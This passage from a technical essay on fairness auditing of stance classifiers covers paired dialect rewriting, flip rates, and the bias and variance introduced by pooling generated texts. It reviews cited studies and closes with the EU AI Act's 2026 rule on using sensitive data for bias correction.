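flip rate = (b + c) / n

The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the size of the gap. If the two are equal, every flip goes in the same direction. If the flip rate is high and the gap is small, rewriting changes many individual labels without making either version worse on average.

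Pairs also allow a more precise estimate of the gap, because each text is compared with its own rewrite. When the gap is near zero, its standard error is about √(b + c) / n, where b + c is the number of pairs in which the classification flips and n is the total number of pairs. If 6 per cent of group A's 600 favourable texts flip, the standard error is √36 / 600 = 0.01. Comparing those 600 texts with the other group's 30 real texts gives a standard error of 0.086 at a TPR of 0.7.

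### The gap between real texts is a different quantity

Suppose a classifier recognises 80 per cent of group A's favourable texts, 74 per cent of the same texts rewritten in group B's dialect, and 65 per cent of the favourable texts that group B wrote. The gap between the two groups' real texts is 15 percentage points. Rewriting accounts for 6 of these, and the other 9 come from all the other differences between the texts, such as group B's subjects and arguments, how openly its members state their views, and any dialect features that the rewriting missed.

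Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured both kinds of gap for gender. They trained classifiers to predict 28 occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. They then compared the classifiers' results on women's and men's real biographies, and on the original biographies and copies of them with the gendered words swapped. The gap between originals and copies was closer to zero for nearly every occupation. For a few, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs.

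The same thing happened with toxic comments. One classifier recognised toxic comments about women 2.8 percentage points less often than those about men, but recognised the female versions of paired comments 2.3 points more often than the male versions.

Chen and colleagues also built a simple word-counting classifier and set the weight of every gendered word to zero. The classifier then gave both versions of a biography the same score, so the paired gap had to be zero. A gap remained on the real biographies for most occupations, because other words also differ between women's and men's biographies. A classifier can therefore pass a paired audit and still be less accurate for one group.

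### Three ways to rewrite a text

Word substitution replaces only a name, pronoun or identity term. It is easy to do and to check, but it usually changes whom a text mentions without changing how its author writes. It can also change the text's stance when the term is part of the argument. For example, "Gay couples deserve the same rights as everyone else" supports same-sex marriage, but replacing "gay" with "straight" leaves a sentence that takes no clear position on it.

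Rule-based conversion changes grammar throughout a text, and the auditor knows exactly which features changed. *VALUE* (2022) has rules for 11 features of African American English, which fluent speakers checked, and *Multi-VALUE* (2022) can insert up to 189 features from several varieties of English. But rules can miss context. "He be working" means that he works regularly, so a rule that turned every "is" into "be" would change the meaning of "He is working this morning." *VALUE* also inserts as many features as it can, and its developers acknowledge that synthetic text does not capture how speakers vary the density of these features.

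Even so, rewriting texts by rule may understate the effect of dialect. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 people to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems in African American English. The models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, correctly answered an average of 60 per cent of the original problems and 53 per cent of the rewritten ones. Synthetic changes to the text also lowered the scores, but by less than the human rewrites.

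A language model can convincingly adapt a whole sentence to its context. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated one model-based converter 7.97 out of 10 for realism. But a language model can also exaggerate the dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans judged whether continuations of tweets contained features of African American English. The real continuations averaged −0.57 and GPT's averaged +0.99, where negative scores mean disagreement. If a classifier reacts to these features, exaggerated rewrites will make the paired gap too large.

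The model may also change the argument, which is a more serious problem for a stance audit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns.

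Rewriting can also change a text's tone. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments to improve them, and the sentiment score moved by more than 20 per cent of its original value in 546 of 749 texts. Some language models misclassify cheerful texts as supportive, so a shift in tone could change the label, and the auditor would wrongly attribute this to dialect. Neither study tested dialect conversion, where such errors may be more or less common.

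If rewriting reverses the stance of 5 per cent of the texts, a perfect classifier will label the two versions differently in exactly those pairs. Both versions therefore need blind labels, as generated texts do, and the auditor should drop pairs whose true stances differ. A similarity score cannot replace this check. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that embeddings of matched dialect sentences were more alike than those of any control pairs, but texts with opposite stances can also have similar embeddings.

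### Flips that have little to do with dialect

A classifier may also change its label when someone rewords a text in the same dialect, so a paired audit needs a control. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers one. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 real tweets from African American English into Standard American English, then back. Six language models labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral.

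| | Gemma 3 | Phi-4 | Mistral | Phi-3 | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes between dialects | 15% | 19% | 21% | 22% | 51% | 53% |
| Label changes after the round trip (estimate) | 3% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 47% |

The second row gives the estimated share of tweets whose label was unchanged after the round trip. I calculated it by dividing the share of tweets whose three versions all got the same label by the share of dialect pairs with matching labels among tweets whose label was unchanged after the round trip. These two published figures come from slightly different sets of tweets, so the estimates could be off by a few points.

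For the first four models, changing the dialect changed the label 2.5 to 6 times as often as the round trip did, which is good evidence that these models react to dialect. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, the two rates were nearly equal, so most of their label changes could come from a general sensitivity to wording.

The paper attributes most of the disagreement to dialect in all six models, because 82 to 95 per cent of it remained among tweets whose label did not change after the round trip. That reasoning is sound for the stable models, but a model with very unstable labels will sometimes give the original and round-trip versions the same label by chance and the dialect version a different one. The simplest correction is to report the control flip rate beside the dialect flip rate.

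### The Dutch hate-speech study

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared four ways of producing counterfactual posts. They used the posts to train classifiers, and audited those classifiers with separate template sentences. They began with 2,649 Dutch posts that contained at least one of 85 terms for social groups, and replaced the terms as follows:

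- A language model found the group term and chose a replacement itself, which gave 15,175 posts.
- A language model chose replacements from the list of 85 terms, which gave 21,562.
- A program tried every term on the list and kept the sentences that GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original, which gave 49,104.
- A program used a dictionary to replace each term with one of the same kind and part of speech, which gave 20,393.

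They then fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch language model, on each set. For the test, they inserted the 85 terms into 34 short templates, such as "hug ___" and "destroy ___". The first three rows of the table measure how much the label changed when only the group term changed, and the last two compare groups. Lower values are fairer in every row.

| | Original classifier | Model's free choice | Model with list | Likelihood | Dictionary |
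|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes, toxic sentences | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Label changes, non-toxic sentences | 0.36 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Label changes, average | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Parity gap | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals written by language models did not improve fairness, particularly for toxic sentences. Their figures support this only for toxic sentences, where all four methods made the results worse. The two language-model sets improved on the original classifier in the average number of label changes and on both group measures. Letting the model choose freely also gave better results than the dictionary on all three measures. The likelihood method did best overall, but it supplied more than twice as many training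 posts as any other, which may explain part of its lead.

The worse results on toxic sentences may partly arise because the classifier was less likely to label text hateful after fine-tuning. The original recognised 91 per cent of offensive posts but only 72 per cent of appropriate ones. After fine-tuning, it recognised 80 to 81 per cent and 81 to 84 per cent respectively. A classifier that labels nearly everything toxic rarely flips on toxic sentences, and one that always gives the same label never flips. A low flip rate is therefore informative only alongside the TPR and FPR.

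The likelihood method also produced some of the strangest sentences, including one about "coming out as young". The language models wrote better Dutch, but one changed the colour in an idiom about blackening someone's name, and another replaced a football club's colours with terms for education. Odd sentences may still train a classifier to ignore group terms, which is all that "hug ___" tests. They would do more harm in an audit set, where the nonsense, rather than the change of group, could cause a prediction to flip.

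### Tweets rated singly and side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in Standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The prompt contained a single tweet in one condition and both versions of it in the other.

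The main measure was Cohen's d, calculated as the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the standard versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of that size would mean that the standard version scored higher in roughly three pairs out of four. For determination, d was below 0.2.

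Showing the versions together increased DeepSeek's effect sizes by 52 per cent on average and raised the number of traits with a d above 0.5 from 8 to 11. The differences also grew for most traits in the other two models, although the side-by-side effects were smaller in other Llama models than in Llama 3.1 8B. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt widened the differences further for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini.

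Because opposite differences cancel in d, Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences. In the side-by-side condition, Llama had smaller effect sizes than GPT-4o-mini but larger absolute differences, as in the table of 100 pairs. The researchers treat absolute differences above zero as evidence of bias, but any model that scores two wordings differently will have them, and the study has no same-dialect control. The effect sizes are better evidence because random changes would mostly cancel. They may still partly reflect the rewriting, for example if the crowdworkers made the tweets more polite.

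These results are about trait ratings, not stance labels, so they do not show that a stance classifier would misread the dialect, but they do affect how an auditor should run the test. If the classifier normally labels one text at a time, the auditor should put the two versions in separate prompts. If it labels posts in batches, the test batches should mix dialects as real batches do.

### Would anyone in the group write this?

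Members of group B might never write texts like the rewritten ones. They may care about different issues, give different reasons, or switch to standard English when they discuss politics. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, acknowledge a version of this problem in their data. They compared 260 sentences in four varieties of English and used a language model to write the two Nigerian versions. Two native speakers checked these versions, but the dialect features reflect what the model learned about Nigerian English.

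The usual reply is that paired rewriting tests whether a classifier is sensitive to a linguistic marker, not how well it performs on a population. Someone who writes "ain't nobody" can reasonably ask whether the phrase changed how a government classifier labelled their post, whether or not the phrase is common in their group. Comparing paired texts is a better way to answer this than comparing real texts from two groups, because dialect and content vary together in the real texts. But pairs can't be used to estimate group B's true positive rate, which requires texts that its members wrote.

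This reply is convincing, but it applies only to the marker tested. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race to three models through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The changes in the models' answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the changes for the same group under different types of cue correlated at only 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the racial difference depended on the cue. An auditor who finds no flips after changing the dialect therefore cannot assume that changing names would cause none.

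The marker also has to resemble the real one. Exaggerated dialect can make a classifier look more sensitive than it is, and rules that miss important features can make it look less sensitive. Starting with real dialect tweets and rewriting them in standard English, as in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, avoids much of this problem because the dialect half of each pair is genuine. But in the running example this would give only 30 favourable pairs, so a flip rate of 10 per cent would be based on three texts.

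## Errors from generated texts and how to check them against real ones

Paired rewriting can't measure group B's true positive rate (TPR), so an auditor who needs it may have to pool real and generated texts. In the running example, group B's "favour" cell then holds 30 real texts and 75 generated ones. Group A's 600 favourable texts are all real, so generator errors distort only group B's TPR.

### The mixture formula

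Let w be the share of a cell's texts that are generated. The measured TPR is the average of the TPRs on real and generated texts, weighted by their shares:

measured TPR = (1 − w) × TPR on real texts + w × TPR on generated texts

Suppose the classifier's true TPR is 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, a real gap of ten points, and that it recognises 85 per cent of the generated "favour" texts. Then

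measured TPR for group B = (30 × 0.70 + 75 × 0.85) / 105 = 0.81

The gap has disappeared, and group B now looks one point better off. The error equals w times the shift, which is the TPR on generated texts minus the TPR on real ones. Here the shift is 0.15 and w is 0.71, so the error is 0.11. If the generated texts were harder than real ones, with a TPR of 0.55, group B's measured TPR would be 0.59 and the gap would double to 21 points.

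Adding the same share of generated text to group A's cell removes the error only if the shift is also the same in both groups. If the generated share is 0.71 in both cells, a shift of 0.05 in group A and 0.15 in group B would still shrink the ten-point gap to three points. The auditor can set the shares but can't control the shifts, and a generator may imitate one group's writing better than the other's. The formula also holds for the false positive rate (FPR), with the "against" cell in place of the "favour" cell.

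### Repetitive and easy texts

Generated texts are often easier to classify than human ones. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write texts expressing a given sentiment or emotion. They trained a small classifier on each set and recorded how often during training it gave each text the intended label. By this measure, most of the generated sets were easier than the human-written ones. In the emotion data, the largest generator did not produce the kind of text that the classifier persistently got wrong.

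Lago and colleagues tried four prompts, from a bare description of the task to an explicit request for ambiguous texts, with examples. None of them had a consistent effect on difficulty, so auditors may not be able to restore the missing hard cases by asking for ambiguous texts, although asking for something more specific, such as sarcasm, might work better. The generators also repeated themselves and copied human examples, and the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed.

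Texts that are easy to learn in training may still be hard for a classifier trained on real texts. Classifiers trained on the generated sentiment data chose the right one of five labels for 38 to 43 per cent of real test sentences, compared with 58 per cent for a classifier trained on human-written data. The two kinds of text evidently differ in ways that affect classifiers, so an audited model could make fewer or more errors on generated texts than on real ones. Lago and colleagues also found that difficulty varied more between classifiers for generated texts than for human ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that the shift measured for one model holds for another.

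A generator can also overuse a superficial cue. When classifiers judge whether one sentence implies another, they tend to answer yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found this complete overlap in 3.9 per cent of the pairs labelled "implied" in data written by Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, compared with 1.6 per cent in the human data.

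Overlap was also about twice as common in pairs with the other labels, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Of all overlapping pairs, 92 per cent were "implied" in the generated data and 90 per cent in the human data, so the cue was only slightly more reliable in the generated data. But a fairness audit calculates TPR and FPR separately, and a cue that becomes more common in every cell can raise both rates while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. In stance data, stock phrases of praise could do this if they appear in both sincere and critical texts.

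### Realistic texts with clearer opinions

A generated text can pass for real and still state its author's opinion more clearly than a real one would. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared three kinds of political prompt that researchers use to measure chatbots' own leanings. The real prompts came from chat logs, the templated ones were made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the fully synthetic ones from detailed instructions and 20 real examples.

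Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The mean rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for synthetic ones and 1.53 for templated ones, where lower is more realistic. This is good evidence that a recent model working from real examples can write convincing short texts. However, the test isn't very sensitive, because the rankers agreed only weakly with one another.

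Two people then labelled the stance of 50 synthetic and 50 real prompts. Their agreement with the intended labels, measured by kappa, was 0.97 for synthetic prompts and 0.84 for real ones. If the three possible stances were equally common, they would have made about one mistake on the synthetic prompts and five on the real ones. Some of the apparent mistakes on real prompts may be errors in the reference labels, which a model assigned and a person corrected. Language models did the same task about equally well on both kinds.

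The human result fits the earlier finding that raters labelled generated arguments almost unanimously but often disagreed on real statements from group discussions. It also came from a generator instructed to convey a stance through assumptions and selective facts, not just loaded words. Asking people whether generated texts look real helps find bad ones, but it doesn't show that a classifier will have the same TPR on them as on real texts.

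### Caricatured dialects and personas

Dialect is harder to imitate than a short chatbot prompt. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models for tweets in African American English and compared the output with about 110,000 tweets from a corpus of probable speakers. The table gives occurrences per 10,000 sentences.

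| | Human tweets | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Multiple negation ("don't never") | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Omitted "is" or "are" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| Habitual "be" ("he be doing") | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

The errors in the table vary by model and by feature. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, while GPT-4o-mini used it half as often as people did. For habitual "be", the two models' positions were reversed. If an audited classifier reacts to "ain't", the choice of generator alone could change group B's measured TPR. The models also avoided many ordinary combinations, such as habitual "be" after "he" or "she".

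The figures for "ain't" are the most reliable, because the program that counted it made no errors on a hand-labelled sample. The program for habitual "be" was 99 per cent accurate, but habitual "be" occurs in fewer than one in 200 sentences written by people, so the program's errors could outnumber the real cases.

Dunlap and McCoy also had the models play African American interviewees telling their life stories. The stories repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army, and they shared many phrases. The tweets mostly lacked these themes. GPT-4o-mini's sentences were also more cheerful than those of real speakers, with an average sentiment of 0.26 compared with 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two models' averages were close to the human one. Some classifiers misclassify cheerful texts as supportive, so texts like GPT-4o-mini's could raise both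 the TPR and the FPR.

Models tend to underuse a dialect when the prompt doesn't ask for it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini five turns from recorded interviews and asked for the next one, without mentioning dialect. A separate classifier found at least one of five grammatical features in 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of the generated turns and in 14 per cent of the human ones. With only 100 human turns, the 14 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points, so the shortfall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

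When Gemini reasoned before answering, it was by far the best at detecting these features but used them least in its own turns. A model's ability to recognise a dialect is therefore poor evidence that it can write in that dialect. Explicitly asking for dialect is not a simple remedy, because De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which such requests increased stereotyping. The models in both studies are small and date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

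Speakers of the dialect can judge whether generated texts read like real ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* includes guidelines for raters who see the beginning of a real post and two machine-written continuations in random order. The raters say which continuation better keeps the writer's style, and whether either uses more dialect features than a real speaker would. An auditor could replace one of the two continuations with the post's real ending. If raters call the generated texts exaggerated much more often than the real ones, the generator isn't good enough for a dialect audit.

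### Wrong labels and softened views

Wrong labels lower the measured TPR, as the earlier example of reversed stances showed. Using a model to screen them out can cause a different error if it rejects too many correctly labelled texts from one side. In *Cognitive Filter Bubble*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, label 100 real posts about feminism. It labelled 42 of the 50 opposed posts correctly but only 28 of the 50 supportive ones. At those rates, keeping only the texts whose labels the model confirmed would turn an evenly split batch into one with a base rate of 0.4. Separate quotas for each cell would restore the base rate, but the surviving supportive texts would probably still be the most explicit ones, which would raise the TPR.

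The screening model may also treat dialects differently. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models for this. The researchers wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in standard and African American English, had each model annotate each version up to 50 times per question, and compared the answers within each pair. A stance auditor could run such pairs through the screening model and reject it if its stance labels depend on the dialect.

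Generators may also write less forcefully for some views than for others. In the study by Chalkidis, GPT-5.4 mini answered requests for help with political writing, and a panel of three other models rated how one-sided each answer was, from 0 for neutral to 2 for wholly one-sided. The answers leaned towards the prompt's side by an average of 1.98 when the synthetic prompts favoured urgent climate action, but only 1.00 when they favoured the opposing view. For immigration, the averages were 1.82 for more open policies and 0.85 for more restrictive ones. The prompts were supposed to be equally strong on both sides, but differences between them may explain some of the gap.

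Suppose the target is a proposal to restrict immigration, and the generator writes supporting texts so mild that the classifier recognises only 60 per cent of them. Group B's measured TPR falls to 0.63, and the true gap of 10 points appears to be 17. For a proposal to admit more immigrants, the same generator might write unusually clear supporting texts, which would hide the gap. These errors could cancel in an average over several targets, even though the result for each target would be wrong.

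Only 2 per cent of the answers to Chalkidis' synthetic prompts were refusals, so an auditor who counted only refusals would miss opinions that had been softened. It is better to have annotators rate the strength of opinion in real and generated texts, then match the proportions of mild and strong opinions within each cell.

The auditor should also tell the model which stance a text must take, rather than ask for its opinion. Di Gisi and colleagues showed Mixtral (released in December 2023) about 50 texts against feminism and asked for its opinion, and 49 of its replies were supportive or neutral.

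### When generated texts make an estimate better

The 30 real texts give an unbiased estimate of group B's true positive rate (TPR), but with a large sampling error. Adding generated texts reduces the sampling error but introduces a bias, so it helps only if the bias is small enough.

The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its squared standard error. Write v for TPR × (1 − TPR), which is 0.21 at a TPR of 0.7. With n real texts alone, the squared error is v / n. Adding m generated texts with shift d changes it to about

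w² × d² + v / (n + m), where w = m / (n + m)

Setting this below v / n and simplifying gives the condition

d² < v × (1/n + 1/m)

With 30 real and 75 generated texts, the shift must be less than 0.10 in either direction. With an unlimited number of generated texts, the limit is √(v / n) = 0.084, the standard error of the estimate from the 30 real texts.

The table shows the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error. For the 30 real texts alone it is 0.084.

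| Shift | 30 real and 75 generated | 30 real and 570 generated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| 0.15 | 0.116 | 0.144 |

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for the shift. It would be based on a standard error of about 0.045 for the first column and 0.019 for the second, regardless of the row. At a shift of 0.15, adding more generated texts makes the estimate worse but its interval narrower.

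Giving generated texts less weight than real ones reduces the error they introduce. If the auditor expects a shift of about 0.10 but doesn't know its direction, the best weight for the 75 generated texts is about 0.35, half their share of the cell. The typical error is then 0.067, compared with 0.084 for the real texts alone. The gain is modest and depends on a guess about the size of the shift.

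### The check needs the texts that are missing

The obvious way to measure the shift is to compare the classifier's TPR on real and generated texts from the same cell. The standard error of that comparison is √(v × (1/n + 1/m)), which equals the limit derived above. A shift just large enough to cancel the benefit of generated texts is therefore only one standard error from zero and would usually not be detected.

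A significance test would usually miss even the 0.15 shift that erased the gap in the running example, because with 30 real and 75 generated texts the shift is only 1.6 times its standard error. In a cell this small, a result of "no significant difference between real and generated texts" is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the two match.

The auditor would need about 260 real favourable texts from group B to detect a shift of 0.08 four times out of five, even with unlimited generated texts. But 260 real texts would already give group B's TPR a standard error of under 0.03, so generated texts would be of further use only if they shifted the TPR by less than that standard error.

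The auditor can also use evidence from larger cells, by comparing the extra batch of 75 generated texts in group A's style, suggested earlier, with group A's 600 real ones. Suppose the classifier recognises 90 per cent of the generated texts, ten points more than of the real ones. If the shift were the same in both groups, group B's true TPR would be 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.06. In the running example the true figure is 0.70, because group B's shift is 0.15, so this adjustment recovers only half of the missing gap. The studies of dialect give good reason to doubt that the shifts would be equal. Other targets on which group B has many labelled texts would provide better evidence, since they involve the same dialect.

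### Synthetic records fitted to real data

The best evidence that synthetic data can improve subgroup tests comes from tabular data. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on a real test set to produce similar rows, then used it to generate many rows for each small group. They estimated a classifier's accuracy on these rows and compared the estimate with its accuracy on a much larger held-out set of real records.

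Across five medical and financial datasets, the synthetic rows generally gave better estimates for small groups than the real test set. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error fell from 20.3 to 11.9 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but an error of 11.9 points would still hide a ten-point gap.

The network had seen only the same test set, so the gain comes from the other groups' data. If age and income are related in the same way for everyone, the network can learn the relationship from the majority and use it to fill in combinations missing from the minority's data. But if the relationship differs in the minority, the network may reproduce the majority's pattern, and a fairness audit may then miss the reason for the classifier's errors. Van Breugel and colleagues measured the accuracy of each group's estimate but not whether gaps between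 groups were preserved, and they warn that the method may fail with only a handful of samples.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, did compare the gaps. In their scheme, an auditor turns sensitive records into synthetic ones, deletes the originals and runs all later audits on the synthetic set. Random noise limits what anyone can infer about a particular person. They computed six fairness measures on real data and on 100 synthetic versions, for five combinations of dataset and classifier. These are some of the results:

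| | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest, parity gap | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours, TPR gap | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| COMPAS, random forest, parity gap | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| COMPAS, random forest, TPR gap | 0.018 | 0.083 |

Yuan and Wang are too generous in concluding that synthetic data preserves fairness properties reasonably well. They rely on the average difference from the real figures, which was below 0.1 in every experiment. But many of the real gaps were themselves small, so an auditor who reported zero for every measure would also have had a low average error. Across the five experiments, the synthetic data's average error was between 72 and 86 per cent of the error from always reporting zero. Two large gaps in the Adult data almost vanished in the synthetic version, and a small one in COMPAS grew more than fourfold.

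How the generator works probably explains much of this. It preserves the totals for each column and the joint counts for selected pairs of columns, chosen to connect all the columns without forming a loop. If sex and income aren't a selected pair, the generated data keep only the part of their relationship that passes through other columns. Yuan and Wang report that results improved when they added the pair of sensitive attribute and true outcome. A generator fitted to real data can therefore lose the relationship the audit is about unless the auditor sets it to preserve that pair.

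### Why a prompted language model is different

A tabular generator estimates the distribution of a particular dataset. With more real records and a sufficiently flexible model, its output should come closer to that dataset. Training it several times also gives some idea of its uncertainty. Van Breugel and colleagues trained up to ten generators on each dataset and used the spread of the resulting accuracy estimates as a margin of error. These intervals contained the true accuracy more often than the usual intervals computed from real test data alone.

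A prompted language model has usually learned nothing from the audit's own texts except a few examples in the prompt, so its imitation of group B's writing comes from its general training. If that imitation is inaccurate, generating more texts won't correct it. Collecting more real texts won't either, unless the auditor uses them to choose examples or retrain the generator. Running the same prompt many times measures how much the output varies, but not how far its average is from real writing. Good results from generators fitted to tabular data are therefore weak evidence that prompted text is reliable.

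Direct evidence about text is more limited. Elbouanani and colleagues got similar politician rankings from real and generated sentences, but their test changed the target and kept the writer's style fixed. Chalkidis found that synthetic prompts worked clearly better than templates. In requests for information about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini's answers leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points on the scale from 0 to 2 with neutral templated prompts, and by 0.39 with neutral synthetic prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral prompt, the average lean was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with synthetic prompts.

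Chalkidis attributes most of the difference to the templates' wording. A phrase such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" has to fit into every template, and readers take it as criticism even when the prompt is meant to be neutral. Real prompts were too scarce to provide a benchmark, so we can't conclude from the study that the lower figure is the model's true lean. But how researchers write test texts can change a result by more than one point on a two-point scale.

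### Correcting estimates with real labelled texts

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap machine predictions with a small set of human labels. It uses the human labels to estimate how far the predictions are off, and then subtracts that error. The simplest way to apply the idea to generated texts gains nothing. The correction would be group B's TPR on real texts minus its TPR on generated ones, so the corrected estimate would be

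0.85 + (0.70 − 0.85) = 0.70

The generated texts cancel out, so the standard error is still 0.084. To lower it, the auditor needs predictions about the same texts that people label, so that the correction varies less than the labels do.

The method works better if a language model labels real texts instead of writing new ones. An auditor often has plenty of texts from group B and lacks only the stance labels. Dunlap and McCoy drew their tweets from a corpus of 1.1 million, although few of those may concern any particular politician. Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 further texts by group B about the target. The 100 texts that people have already labelled must be a random sample from the same source. The language model and the audited classifier then each label all of the texts, the model for stance and the classifier for whatever it normally predicts.

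| | Model's labels, 10,000 texts | Model's labels, 100 texts | Human labels, 100 texts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 34% | 33% | 30% | 31% |
| Favourable, and classified "favour" | 25% | 24% | 21% | 22% |

On the 100 texts with both kinds of label, the model's figure is three points too high in each row, so the auditor subtracts three points from the figures for the 10,000 texts. The estimated true positive rate is then 22 / 31 = 0.71.

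The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If they disagree on 9 of the 100 texts, and the audited classifier labels about half of those "favour", the standard error of the TPR falls from 0.084 to about 0.055. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take about 70 favourable texts instead of 30. If the model labels badly, the correction becomes noisier and the interval widens, but the estimate stays nearly unbiased in reasonably large samples. An estimate from pooled generated texts can be biased even in large samples.

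This approach also doesn't need equal base rates, because the auditor can use each group's TPR and FPR to calculate the results at any base rate with the formulas given earlier. Generated text is still useful when even unlabelled real texts are scarce, or when the auditor wants to test a particular wording.

### Results to report

An audit that uses generated texts should report each group's TPR and FPR separately for real and generated texts, with the number of texts behind each figure. In the running example, readers would see 0.70 on 30 real texts and 0.85 on 75 generated ones, and could tell that the combined 0.81 depends mostly on the generated texts. The audit should also report these figures for the batch in group A's style.

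The audit should also show how the result changes with the generated share. In the example, the mixture formula gives these values:

| Generated share of group B's "favour" cell | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's measured TPR | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gap (group A minus group B) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

If the audit's threshold is five points, the verdict changes from fail to pass once generated texts make up a third of the cell, which takes only 15 of them. A verdict that changes at such a low share depends on the generator, so the auditor should report that there are too few real texts to decide whether the classifier passes.

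The third check compares results by generator. If the 75 texts come from three models, each model supplies only 25, and the TPR on each batch has a standard error of about 0.07. A ten-point difference between generators could be due to chance. Extra texts are easy to generate, so the auditor can make several hundred more per model for this comparison and leave them out of the main estimate.

If generators disagree about group B, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because they can share the same faults. Lago and colleagues found that the sentiment sets generated by Llama and Qwen were almost identical in difficulty, and that most of the generated sentiment sets were easier than the human one. The auditor should also record whether any generator is related to the audited model, since this can introduce further errors.

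### The EU rule on sensitive data

Collecting more real texts may be difficult for legal reasons. EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, among other things. A stance audit by ethnic group can involve the first two, because it links a person's ethnic origin to their view of a politician.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to allow more use of sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. The amending act is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, according to a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the earlier legal basis for this use applied only to high-risk systems, and the amendment extends it to providers and deployers of all AI systems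 and models. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that such processing be "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test of "strict necessity".

The rule is now in Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several conditions for using sensitive data, including limits on re-use, up-to-date security and deletion once the bias has been corrected. Under a further condition, as DLA Piper summarises it, a provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't effectively achieve the aim.

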